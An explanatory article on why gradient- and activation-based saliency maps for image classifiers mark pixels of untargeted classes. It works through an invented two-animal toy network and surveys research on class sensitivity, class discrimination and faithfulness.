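# Gradient-based and activation-based heatmaps: why pixels of other classes are marked, and what that says about a model's decision

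## Class scores, heatmaps and what it means for a map to be specific to a class

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a score to every class on a fixed list. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on a photograph that is meant to show which pixels mattered for the score of one class. A single photograph can therefore have as many heatmaps as the list has classes, which is a thousand for ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research. Whoever makes the map picks the class, called the target class, which does not have to be the one the network predicts or the one a person would name. Every other class is an untargeted class for that map, though the network learned it in training too.

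The usual demonstration uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues used VGG-16, a widely used classifier, to make two maps of such a photograph with each method, for the classes "tiger cat" and "boxer" (a dog breed). Guided backpropagation, which sends an altered signal from the class score back to the pixels, produced nearly identical maps. With their own method, Grad-CAM, the cat map covered the cat and the dog map covered the dog. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeats the test with a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, and includes a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. That method's maps changed with the class, but its cat map still marked both animals.

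If a heatmap for the class "cat" marks a dog in the same image, the mark could be an artefact of the method, or it could be correct, because the network may use the dog when it scores the cat. To tell which, we need to know how the network computes the score and what a good map should show. Researchers apply at least three standards for what a good map should show, and these do not always agree.

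### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks. A convolution lays a small grid of weights over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position with the same weights, and the sums form a new grid. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then computes max(0, x) for each number x in the grid, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is called a feature map, or an activation. A layer holds many feature maps, one for each set of weights, and later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input instead of pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between high-level content, such as parts of objects, and spatial detail. The fully connected layers at the end of many networks lose this spatial detail.

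A feature map has positions and a class score has none. Many networks get from one to the other by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the average of all its values. If F_k is the average of feature map k, the score of class c is a weighted sum:

S_c = Σ_k w_k,c × F_k

Each pair of feature and class has its own weight, which can be negative. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) writes the pooling step as a sum over positions, where others use an average. The two differ by a factor equal to the number of positions, which drops out when software scales the map for display. The paper also sets the bias, a constant that networks often add to each score, to zero and reports that this hardly affects classification.

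Class scores, or logits, can take any value. Softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The main heatmap methods explain a class's score rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason when discussing a related technique, which generates an artificial image to represent a class. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so a map of the cat's probability would mix evidence for the cat with evidence against the other classes. Using the score avoids this, but a dog in the image can still affect the cat score, because a network can learn a negative weight from a dog feature to that score.

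The gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives, one for each input value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that value increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, the gradient would be the list of weights and would be the same for every image. Real networks are far from linear, so the gradient at a given image provides a linear approximation of the score that is accurate only for images close to it. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass from the score back to the pixels. At each ReLU, it leaves the derivative unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero where the input was negative. Stopping the pass at a layer of feature maps gives the derivative of the score with respect to each value in those maps.

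### The two-animal example

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these quantities easier to follow. The one below is an invented illustration that nobody trained. Its image has two regions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and each region consists of two pixels, p and q. Some pixel values are negative, which is normal: Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, trained their network on images centred on zero. In each region the network computes three features by the same formulas:

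cat = max(0, p − q)
dog = max(0, q − p)
fur = max(0, p + q)

Each formula is a convolution with two weights, followed by a ReLU. The network then averages each feature over the two regions and computes each of the two class scores as a weighted sum of these averages.

| | Pixels (p, q) | Cat feature | Dog feature | Fur feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left region (cat) | (3, −1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Right region (dog) | (−0.5, 2.5) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
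| Average | | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Weight in the cat score | | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the dog score | | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The cat score is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the dog score is −2 + 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. Softmax gives the cat a probability of about 73% and the dog about 27%, so the network predicts a cat. A heatmap can be computed for either class.

The dog feature lowers the cat score by 1.5. It is evidence against the cat, meaning image content that lowers the target's score. The fur feature is shared evidence because it adds 1 to both scores. This doesn't change the probabilities, since softmax with two classes depends only on the difference between the scores. The dog's region contains both kinds of evidence, because its dog feature lowers the cat score and its fur raises it.

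### Where each family of methods reads its map

Gradient-based maps are computed at the level of pixels. Simonyan and colleagues introduced them for deep image classifiers in 2013, and credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. The method takes the derivative of the target's score with respect to each pixel value and displays its magnitude. A colour pixel has three values, so its brightness on the map is the largest of the three magnitudes.

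An activation-based map is a weighted sum of the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, with weights that depend on the target class. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels each position corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide, and the enlarged maps look like soft blobs. Zhou and colleagues started this line of work in 2015 with class activation mapping (CAM), which requires a network with global average pooling just before its output. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), which doesn't require this pooling because it obtains its weights from the gradient.

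Grad-CAM also uses gradients, and sources differ on which family it belongs to. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists it beside the plain pixel gradient as a "gradient-only" method. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) calls both CAM and Grad-CAM activation-based. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) treats the pixel gradient and Grad-CAM as variants of one procedure and classifies them under backpropagation. Whatever the label, the two methods differ in practice in the layer at which they read the map and in how they weight it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the feature maps, so every position in a feature map gets the same weight, whereas a pixel gradient can differ from one pixel to the next.

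For some years, the behaviour of these methods on untargeted classes got little attention, partly because few people printed maps for those classes. The 2013 examples were all maps for the highest-scoring class. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called showing explanations only for the correct label an unfortunate trend and argued that it creates false confidence in the method and in the model. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also observes that most methods consider only the map of the true class. In an early exception, Zhou and colleagues printed CAM maps for the top five predictions on a photograph of a dome. The highlighted area changed with the class, from the round upper part of the building for "dome" to the flat lower part for "palace". *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative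 Introspection* (2016) also recommends using CAM for classes other than the correct one, as a hint about the features the network has learned for them.

### Class-sensitive, class-discriminative, faithful

A method is class-sensitive if its map changes when the target class changes. We can check this by comparing maps of the same image for two classes, without knowing where the objects are. Williamson and colleagues take the two highest-scoring classes and count how many of the top 5% of pixels their maps share. Rebuffi and colleagues compute the correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. Class sensitivity alone is a weak requirement, since a program that ignored the classifier and drew a different random pattern for each class would meet it.

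A method is class-discriminative if its map marks objects of the target class and not objects of other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues make this one of their two requirements for a good visual explanation, along with fine detail. Checking it requires outside knowledge, usually outlines or boxes that people drew around the objects. A method with no connection to the classifier under study, such as an object detector that draws a box around the cat on request, can pass this check too.

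A map is faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on. The fullest discussion of the term comes from work on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it. They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject human-made labels, because labels record what the model ought to do, and an explanation should work for both wrong and right predictions.

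The remaining test is to erase the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. Even this test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. They also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

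Selvaraju and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 2,510 images. They covered patches of each image, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the resulting map with those of several methods by rank correlation, where 1 means that two maps rank positions in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These figures support their claim that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of these methods, but they are low enough that many of the marks may have little to do with the score.

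A faithful map can mark a region that no person would have chosen. The Grad-CAM paper describes a version of VGG-16 fine-tuned to tell doctors from nurses with about 250 search-engine pictures of each. Its maps marked faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor pictures showed men while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. Maps that marked the white coat and the stethoscope would have looked more sensible, but they would have hidden the model's reliance on gender. Adding male nurses and female doctors, while keeping the number of pictures the same, raised accuracy on a gender-balanced test set from 82% to 90%.

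According to *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), a faithful method should give different explanations for different decisions, so a method that is not class-sensitive cannot be faithful. This inference is sound when the scores for two classes depend on different parts of the image, which they don't always do.

### Two breeds with shared evidence

Suppose a method produces heatmaps for "terrier" and "poodle" from a photograph of one terrier. The muzzle, the ears and much of the coat plausibly raise both scores. A faithful method would mark these features in both maps, so the maps would overlap heavily and the method would do badly on a test of class sensitivity. Class discrimination would not help separate the maps, because the photograph contains only one dog to mark.

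Williamson and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect maps for unrelated classes, such as an airplane and a barbell, to differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle. But they also want a map to show what is distinctive of its target, and in their example of a tiger shark and a great white shark, they would remove the marine features that both species share. That changes the question, for example from why the terrier score is high to why it is higher than the poodle score. The shared fur belongs in the answer to the first question but not the second, for which the right tool is a contrastive map, which explains a target against one or more named alternatives. Both questions are reasonable, but it is less reasonable to fault a map made to answer the first for not answering the second.

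The choice of classes in a sensitivity test therefore matters. The top two predictions for a photograph may well be similar classes, in which case a correct method would produce some overlap. For this or a similar reason, Williamson and colleagues set a lenient standard, passing any method whose median overlap is significantly below 50%. Comparing the highest-scoring class with the lowest avoids most shared evidence, but the lowest-scoring class is hardly ever in the picture.

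### A target that is not in the image

Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The flute map may be wrong, as most people assume, but it is hard to say what a correct one would look like.

One view is that the map for a class absent from the image should be empty or meaningless. Rebuffi and colleagues expect the map of the lowest-scoring class to be uninformative because that class is not in the image, so they want its correlation with the map of the top class to be near zero. Selvaraju and colleagues make a similar assumption in one of their localisation tests, which counts a map for an absent class as correct if its highest value stays below a threshold.

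But the network still computes a flute score for the husky image, and the image's contents affect that score. If the dog's head lowers it, a map that keeps the sign should mark the head as negative. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations for several methods, including Grad-CAM, and attributed them to opposed relationships between classes that the network had learned. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* therefore accepts a correlation at or below zero. If a stick in the background raises the flute score, a faithful map should mark the stick as positive, even though the image contains no flute. So the matching husky and flute maps are suspicious, but they do not prove a fault. Rudin concludes more cautiously from these maps that the location of the relevant pixels does not tell a user what the network does with those pixels.

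A model can give its highest score to a class that is not in the image. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of an octopus that VGG-16 classifies as an eel with a probability of 70%. A map for "eel" cannot be class-discriminative here because there is no eel to mark, but a faithful map would mark whatever in the octopus or the sea floor raised the eel score. Nobody knows what that was, and the chapter describes this lack of a ground truth as the big issue with all such methods.

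Selvaraju and colleagues altered their cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the boxer still fell on the animals, and the airliner map seemed to fall on the background. They interpret this as robustness to adversarial noise. The result is also consistent with the difference between scores and probabilities, since a cat can still raise the cat score when a very high airliner score brings the cat's probability close to zero.

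### A dog that lowers the cat score

In the two-animal example, the cat score depends on the dog because the dog feature has a weight of −1. A faithful map for the cat has to reflect this somehow, and its appearance depends on how the method treats the minus sign. A method can keep the sign and show the dog in a second colour. It can drop the sign and show only size, in which case the dog appears in the same colour as the cat and a reader will probably mistake it for evidence for the cat. Or it can set negative values to zero, which leaves the dog blank. The same numbers could produce any of these maps, but only the one with the blank dog would satisfy someone who wanted a class-discriminative map.

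Simonyan and colleagues display only the size of the gradient, not its sign. In Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero with a final ReLU, reasoning that negative positions probably belong to other categories in the image. They report that without this step the maps sometimes highlight more than the target class and localise it less well. They also reverse the sign of the gradient to map the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the target, and print one such map for the cat and one for the dog. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for the cat can therefore leave the dog unmarked even if the dog strongly lowers the cat score.

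Even a map that keeps the sign loses information when one region both raises and lowers a score. In the two-animal example, the dog feature in the right-hand region lowers the cat score, while the fur there raises it. A map with one value per region can show only the net result.

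## Why the input gradient marks pixels of other classes

The input gradient is the oldest of these heatmaps and the simplest to compute. In an image of a cat and a dog, it often marks the dog even when computed for the cat class. This happens partly because all classes in the network use the same features, and partly because of how software turns derivatives into brightness in the method's last steps. The two-animal example is simple enough to separate these causes.

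### The recipe

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight gives the pixel's importance for class c. For a deep network, they replace these weights with the gradient at the given image, which supplies the weights of the linear approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion). Making the map then takes four steps:

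1. Run the image forward through the network to get the class scores.
2. Choose a target class and backpropagate from its score to the pixels. This gives one derivative, positive or negative, for every colour value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.
3. Drop the signs.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three magnitudes (red, green and blue) and display it as brightness.

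In symbols, the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j is

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c / ∂x_ijk|

where k runs over the three colours. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" gives a second interpretation of the bright pixels, as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and says that one can expect them to lie on the object. That expectation doesn't follow from the definition, because changing a pixel on some other object can also affect the target's score. The paper's evidence was a localisation contest, in which boxes made from the maps for the top five predictions had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which had trained on the objects' locations, had an error of 29.9%. The maps clearly carry information about where objects are, but most photographs in ImageNet have one main object,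 so the contest could hardly distinguish a map that finds the target from a map that finds whatever object is there.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the map by how an infinitesimal change to a single pixel affects the score. People who look at a heatmap of a cat and a dog usually want to know what each animal contributed to the score, which is a different quantity.

### All classes share the same derivatives

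Write F(x) for the last features before the class scores, as a list of numbers, and w_c for the list of weights that class c gives them. The score is S_c = w_c · F(x), plus a constant that has no effect on the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is

∇S_c = J(x)ᵀ w_c

J(x) is a table with one row for each feature and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the derivative of that row's feature with respect to that column's pixel value. The gradient for class c is the sum of the rows of J(x), each multiplied by its feature's weight for class c.

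J depends on the image but not on the target class. In the network of Simonyan and colleagues, F has 4,096 numbers, so J has 4,096 rows, and choosing a class only chooses how to weight them. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the gradient in the same way, as a shared derivative multiplied by class weights. (The gradient of a softmax probability is different, because it also involves the weights of the other classes.)

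A class can mark a pixel only if some feature responds to it, and most classes will mark a pixel to some extent if many features respond strongly to it. A dog that the network recognises probably excites many features, so its pixels have large entries in J. The dog would disappear from the cat map only if the weighted rows cancelled at all of its pixels, and ordinary training rewards correct classification rather than such cancellation.

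The layers between the class score and the pixels make this worse. Rebuffi and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the features of each layer of two networks, and accuracy generally rose with depth. Features close to the pixels carry little information about the class. A pixel gradient passes back through all these layers, including the early ones, whose edge and texture filters are shared by all classes.

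### The two-animal example, continued

In the example, F contains the averages of the cat, dog and fur features over the two regions. The first three rows of the table below are J, and the last two are the gradients.

| | Left p | Left q | Right p | Right q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat feature | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average dog feature | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average fur feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
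| Gradient of the cat score | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Gradient of the dog score | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The halves come from averaging over two regions. The zeros come from the ReLUs. The cat feature is off in the dog's region, so a small change there doesn't affect it, and the same goes for the dog feature in the cat's region. To get the gradient of the cat score, we take the cat row, subtract the dog row and add half the fur row.

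The recipe keeps the largest magnitude among the three colour values of a pixel. Doing the same with the two values of each region gives 0.75 in both regions, for the cat class and for the dog class. The two heatmaps are therefore identical and both cover both animals, even though the signed gradients differ in every entry and have a correlation of −1.

The gradient contained the class information, but the display discarded it. Keeping the signs still wouldn't have shown which animal was which, because the gradient of the cat score is (0.75, −0.25) at both the cat and the dog. Raising p and lowering q increases the cat score in both places, by strengthening the cat feature at the cat and weakening the dog feature at the dog. Adding the two values instead of taking the larger magnitude doesn't help either, because the sum is 0.5 everywhere for both targets.

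What separates the animals is multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel and adding up the products within a region. This is gradient times input:

| | Left region (cat) | Right region (dog) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: cat | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Target: dog | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The sums are the class scores. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) explains that a network of this kind without constant terms acts on any one image as a linear function. For ReLU and max pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood), the weights of that function are the gradient. Gradient times input therefore divides each class score among the pixels. The dog's region contributes −1.0 to the cat score, with −1.5 from the dog feature and 0.5 from the fur.

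### Three causes

We can separate the causes of the mark on the dog by changing one thing at a time in the example and recomputing the cat map each time.

| Version of the example | Brightness of left region | Brightness of right region | Contribution of right region to the cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| Fur has no weight in the cat score | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Dog feature has no weight in the cat score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
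| A nearly blank patch, (0.1, 0), replaces the dog | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

When the fur has no weight, the dog is only evidence against the cat. Its pixels are still as bright as the cat's, because brightness depends only on the size of the derivatives, and a feature that lowers the score has derivatives as large as one that raises it.

When the dog feature has no weight, the dog's region keeps a third of its brightness because of its fur. This is shared evidence, and the mark is correct because the fur on the dog raises the cat score. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the same situation in satellite and aerial images. If some class in the picture influences the scores of both the target and another class, their maps can look very similar because the same area dominates both. Changing the colour scale would not remove such marks.

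The nearly blank patch contains no dog and contributes almost nothing to the cat score, but it is as bright as the cat in the heatmap. The cat feature is only weakly active there, and a ReLU has the same derivative whether its output is 0.1 or 4. The gradient measures how much a small change would affect the score, and that effect is the same for the patch as for the cat. Part of a dog can be marked for the same reason if it weakly activates a feature of the target class.

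The input gradient can also fail to mark pixels that matter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature may saturate the score, so that it has a large effect overall but a small derivative at the given image. Suppose a score equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the feature contributes the entire score, but the derivative of the score with respect to x is zero. A cat whose features are saturated could therefore look darker in the heatmap than a dog whose features are not.

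Gradients are also noisy because they measure the effect of very small changes. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image's pixel values slightly, in small steps along a random direction, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The image looked the same to a person and the network still classified it correctly at each step, but the derivatives changed sharply relative to the largest derivative in the image. They conjecture that some of the speckle on gradient maps comes from this meaningless local variation. Such speckle can fall on any object, including those of untargeted classes, and isn't evidence of how the network treats those classes.

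### Putting the sign back

Dropping the sign causes problems, but Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values produced clearer pictures on ImageNet. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, a positive derivative means that more white in that place supports the class. In ImageNet, colours and lighting vary. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives for "ball", and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are evidence for a ball.

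The sign of a derivative shows whether a higher pixel value would raise or lower the class score. To find whether the pixel's current value is evidence for or against the class, we multiply the derivative by that value and check the sign of the product. In the two-animal example, the left q has a derivative of −0.25 for the cat and a value of −1, so it adds 0.25 to the cat score.

Gradient times input always assigns zero to a pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight the ball, however much the network relies on it. If the software subtracts the average image first, pixels that match the average get zero instead. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that sharp edges in the map may come from the photograph rather than from the gradient.

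Integrated gradients addresses saturation. Its user chooses a baseline image x′, often all zeros, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image before multiplying. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* gives the formula:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∇S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturated score above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score, whereas gradient times input gives 0. In the two-animal example the two methods agree, because multiplying all the pixels by the same positive number doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. Integrated gradients therefore also gives the dog −1.0 for the cat score, keeping the negative sign.

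SmoothGrad reduces noise in the gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed derivatives, so fluctuations in opposite directions cancel. Evidence against the class and evidence shared between classes don't cancel, because they are present in every noisy copy.

Even when a method computes signed values, the displayed heatmap often omits the signs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses the absolute gradient as its plain map, and ends both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with an "absolute channel-sum" that turns the values for a pixel's colour channels into a single positive number. In the two-animal example, this last step would show the dog in the cat map at 40% of the cat's brightness, without indicating that the dog's contribution was negative.

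Smilkov and colleagues report that SmoothGrad separates objects better than the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. They made maps for two classes in the same photograph, scaled each to run from 0 to 1, displayed the difference in red and blue, and compared the results by eye. Subtracting one map from the other also removes whatever they have in common, so the result can show a clean red cat and blue dog even if each map marks both animals. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* prints the maps separately, which may be why its smoothed cat map still shows marks on the dog.

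### Does the choice of class change the map?

Researchers have disagreed about the more basic question of whether the gradient map responds to the target class at all. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that it hardly does. They treat backpropagation as a second network that runs from the scores back to the image. Its two inputs are the chosen neuron, which for a heatmap is the target class, and a record of which ReLUs were on and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling neighbourhood during the forward pass.

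Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early deep classifier. They kept the record of that run fixed and changed the neuron they started from, using the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting images barely differed, especially when they started from the deepest layers. They concluded that the gradient highlights whatever foreground object the network has detected, and that a user cannot redirect it by choosing another class.

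A second experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The gradient map for each photograph's highest-scoring class was given to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough map into an outline. The photographs covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the network's thousand classes. For the other 230, the highest-scoring class was necessarily the wrong name for the object. GrabCut's outlines still overlapped with the hand-drawn ones by 57% on average, against 46% when it started from a fixed blob instead of a map. The paper gives one average for all categories, so the overlap may have been lower for those 230, but a map that marked only pixels of its own class should have done poorly on about half of the categories.

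Nie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two years later. They used VGG-16 to make gradient maps of a tabby cat for the highest-scoring class and several random ones, and reported that the map "changes greatly". They then made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change with the class.

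Later papers cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper for opposite findings. Nie and colleagues list it among earlier work showing that the gradient is very sensitive to the class, while Rebuffi and colleagues cite it for the claim that gradient maps tend to be insensitive to the class. The 2016 paper supports Rebuffi and colleagues' reading.

Differences in how sign is treated can explain much of this disagreement. In the two-animal example, the distance between the signed gradients for cat and dog is about 89% of the maximum possible for two gradients of their length, so the method would score as highly class-sensitive on a distance measure. Yet the maximum-absolute maps are identical. The two findings can both hold for the same gradient if one test compares signed values and the other compares where the marks are.

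This explanation doesn't fit the 2016 pictures perfectly. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the largest magnitude over the colours for the outlines, but they seem to have kept the sign in the printed images by mapping the full range of values to shades. The likeness they saw may then come from how people look at grainy pictures. Viewers notice where the grain is strong but can't easily see that light and dark specks have swapped places, so the effect is roughly the same as dropping the sign.

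The distances that Nie and colleagues measured are also weaker evidence than they appear. The gradient's average distance was large both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. According to their analysis, the gradient of a simple random network is approximately noise. Two patterns of noise are far apart too, so a large distance cannot show that the marks moved from one object to another. They also altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a fur hat), and the gradient map changed markedly. But, as they note, the alteration switched some ReLUs, so it changed J as well as the class weights.

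### The most and the least probable class

Rebuffi and colleagues also used their test, which correlates the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, to compare ways of combining the values at a position. They ran it with VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and computed the rank correlation at several layers. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer.

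The summed gradient, which adds the signed derivatives at each position, had a negative correlation. The sum of gradient times activation, the equivalent of gradient times input at a later layer, also had one. Rebuffi and colleagues describe summing as a kind of vote in which channels for and against a class offset each other, so opposed classes can give opposed maps. They don't list the maximum-absolute gradient among the methods with negative correlations. That method cannot show such opposition, because removing the signs makes exactly opposite maps identical.

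The choice of classes probably contributes to the negative values. The lowest-scoring class has the weights that fit the active features worst, so its weights tend to oppose those of the top class. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the test to time series, describes the extreme case, where a classifier has only two classes and their maps are nearly the inverse of each other. The paper also warns that an unfaithful method can add its own bias to the result and hide what the model does.

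In 2020, *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* repeated the test on two other photo collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC, with two networks. Guided backpropagation did worst, Grad-CAM did best with values near or below zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients fell in between. A more recent result is more favourable to the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet50. The mean correlation was 0.032 in size for the gradient, 0.024 for SmoothGrad and 0.029 for integrated gradients.

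An average so close to zero suggests that the maps were signed, because maps of magnitudes would tend to highlight the same foreground. The standard deviation for the gradient was 0.23, so some pairs of maps were noticeably alike and others noticeably opposed. Satkiewicz and colleagues use the measure only as a sanity check. One of their own methods scored 0.212, which they suggest may partly reflect visual structure that the classes share.

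These correlations don't show whether the marks fall on the right object. Rebuffi and colleagues tested that with the pointing game, which makes a map for each class in a photograph and counts a hit if the brightest point lies on an object of that class. A photograph counts as difficult if the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class is present. The table gives the percentage of hits on PASCAL VOC photographs. Each method is scored at its best layer, which for these three was never the input pixels.

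| Value at each position | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude of the gradient | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Sum of the signed gradient | 80.0 | 62.9 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Sum of gradient times activation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on all photographs and 42.4% on the difficult ones. The summed gradient responds to the class strongly enough to produce negative correlations, but it finds the target less often than the maximum-absolute gradient does. Keeping the sign made the map more class-sensitive but not more class-discriminative. The improvement on the difficult photographs came from multiplying by the activation, just as the separation of the cat from the dog in the two-animal example came from multiplying by the pixel values.

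## Modified backward rules, whose maps barely depend on the class

The input gradient changes with the target class, although showing only its magnitude can hide the change. Other methods alter the signal on its way back through the network. Their maps are usually much cleaner than the gradient's, but nearly the same for every class. The best known is guided backpropagation, which gave almost identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in the Grad-CAM paper. In these methods, most of the class information is lost before the signal reaches the pixels, so displaying the signs doesn't recover it.

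### Passing a signal back through a ReLU

Let y be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above in the backward pass. For the true gradient, R is the derivative of the class score with respect to the ReLU's output, so a negative R means that more of this feature would lower the score. The methods differ in when they let R through:

- True gradient: pass R if y > 0, otherwise pass 0.
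- DeconvNet: pass R if R > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass R if both y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

The gradient's rule is simply the chain rule. Nie and colleagues call the condition on R a backward ReLU, and it has no basis in calculus. It deletes evidence against the class at every layer, which sounds like a good way to get rid of the dog in a cat map. In the two-animal example it works quite well:

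| Values at (p, q) | Cat target, left region (cat) | Cat target, right region (dog) | Dog target, left region (cat) | Dog target, right region (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| DeconvNet | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.75) |

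In the cat map from guided backpropagation, the dog is a third as bright as the cat, and its remaining brightness comes from its fur. DeconvNet gives the same values in the cat and dog regions because its rule does not use y. Without pooling layers, a DeconvNet map for a class depends only on the network's weights, so it would be the same for any photograph.

Both methods were first used to look at features, not to explain classes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used DeconvNet to examine a single activation by setting all the other activations in the layer to zero and sending the result back down to the pixels. Where the network has max pooling, DeconvNet records which position held the maximum in each neighbourhood and uses these records, called "switches", to put the signal back in the right place. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and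 colleagues (2014) built a network without max pooling, and therefore without switches. They introduced guided backpropagation as a variant of DeconvNet that suits a wider range of networks.

The two-animal example has three features, with weights chosen by hand. In real networks, where a layer has hundreds of features, the backward ReLU has a very different effect.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

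Nie and colleagues start with an untrained network whose weights are all drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They prove that for large N the network's guided-backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class we choose. The proof relies on several premises, which are easiest to follow for one small patch of the image.

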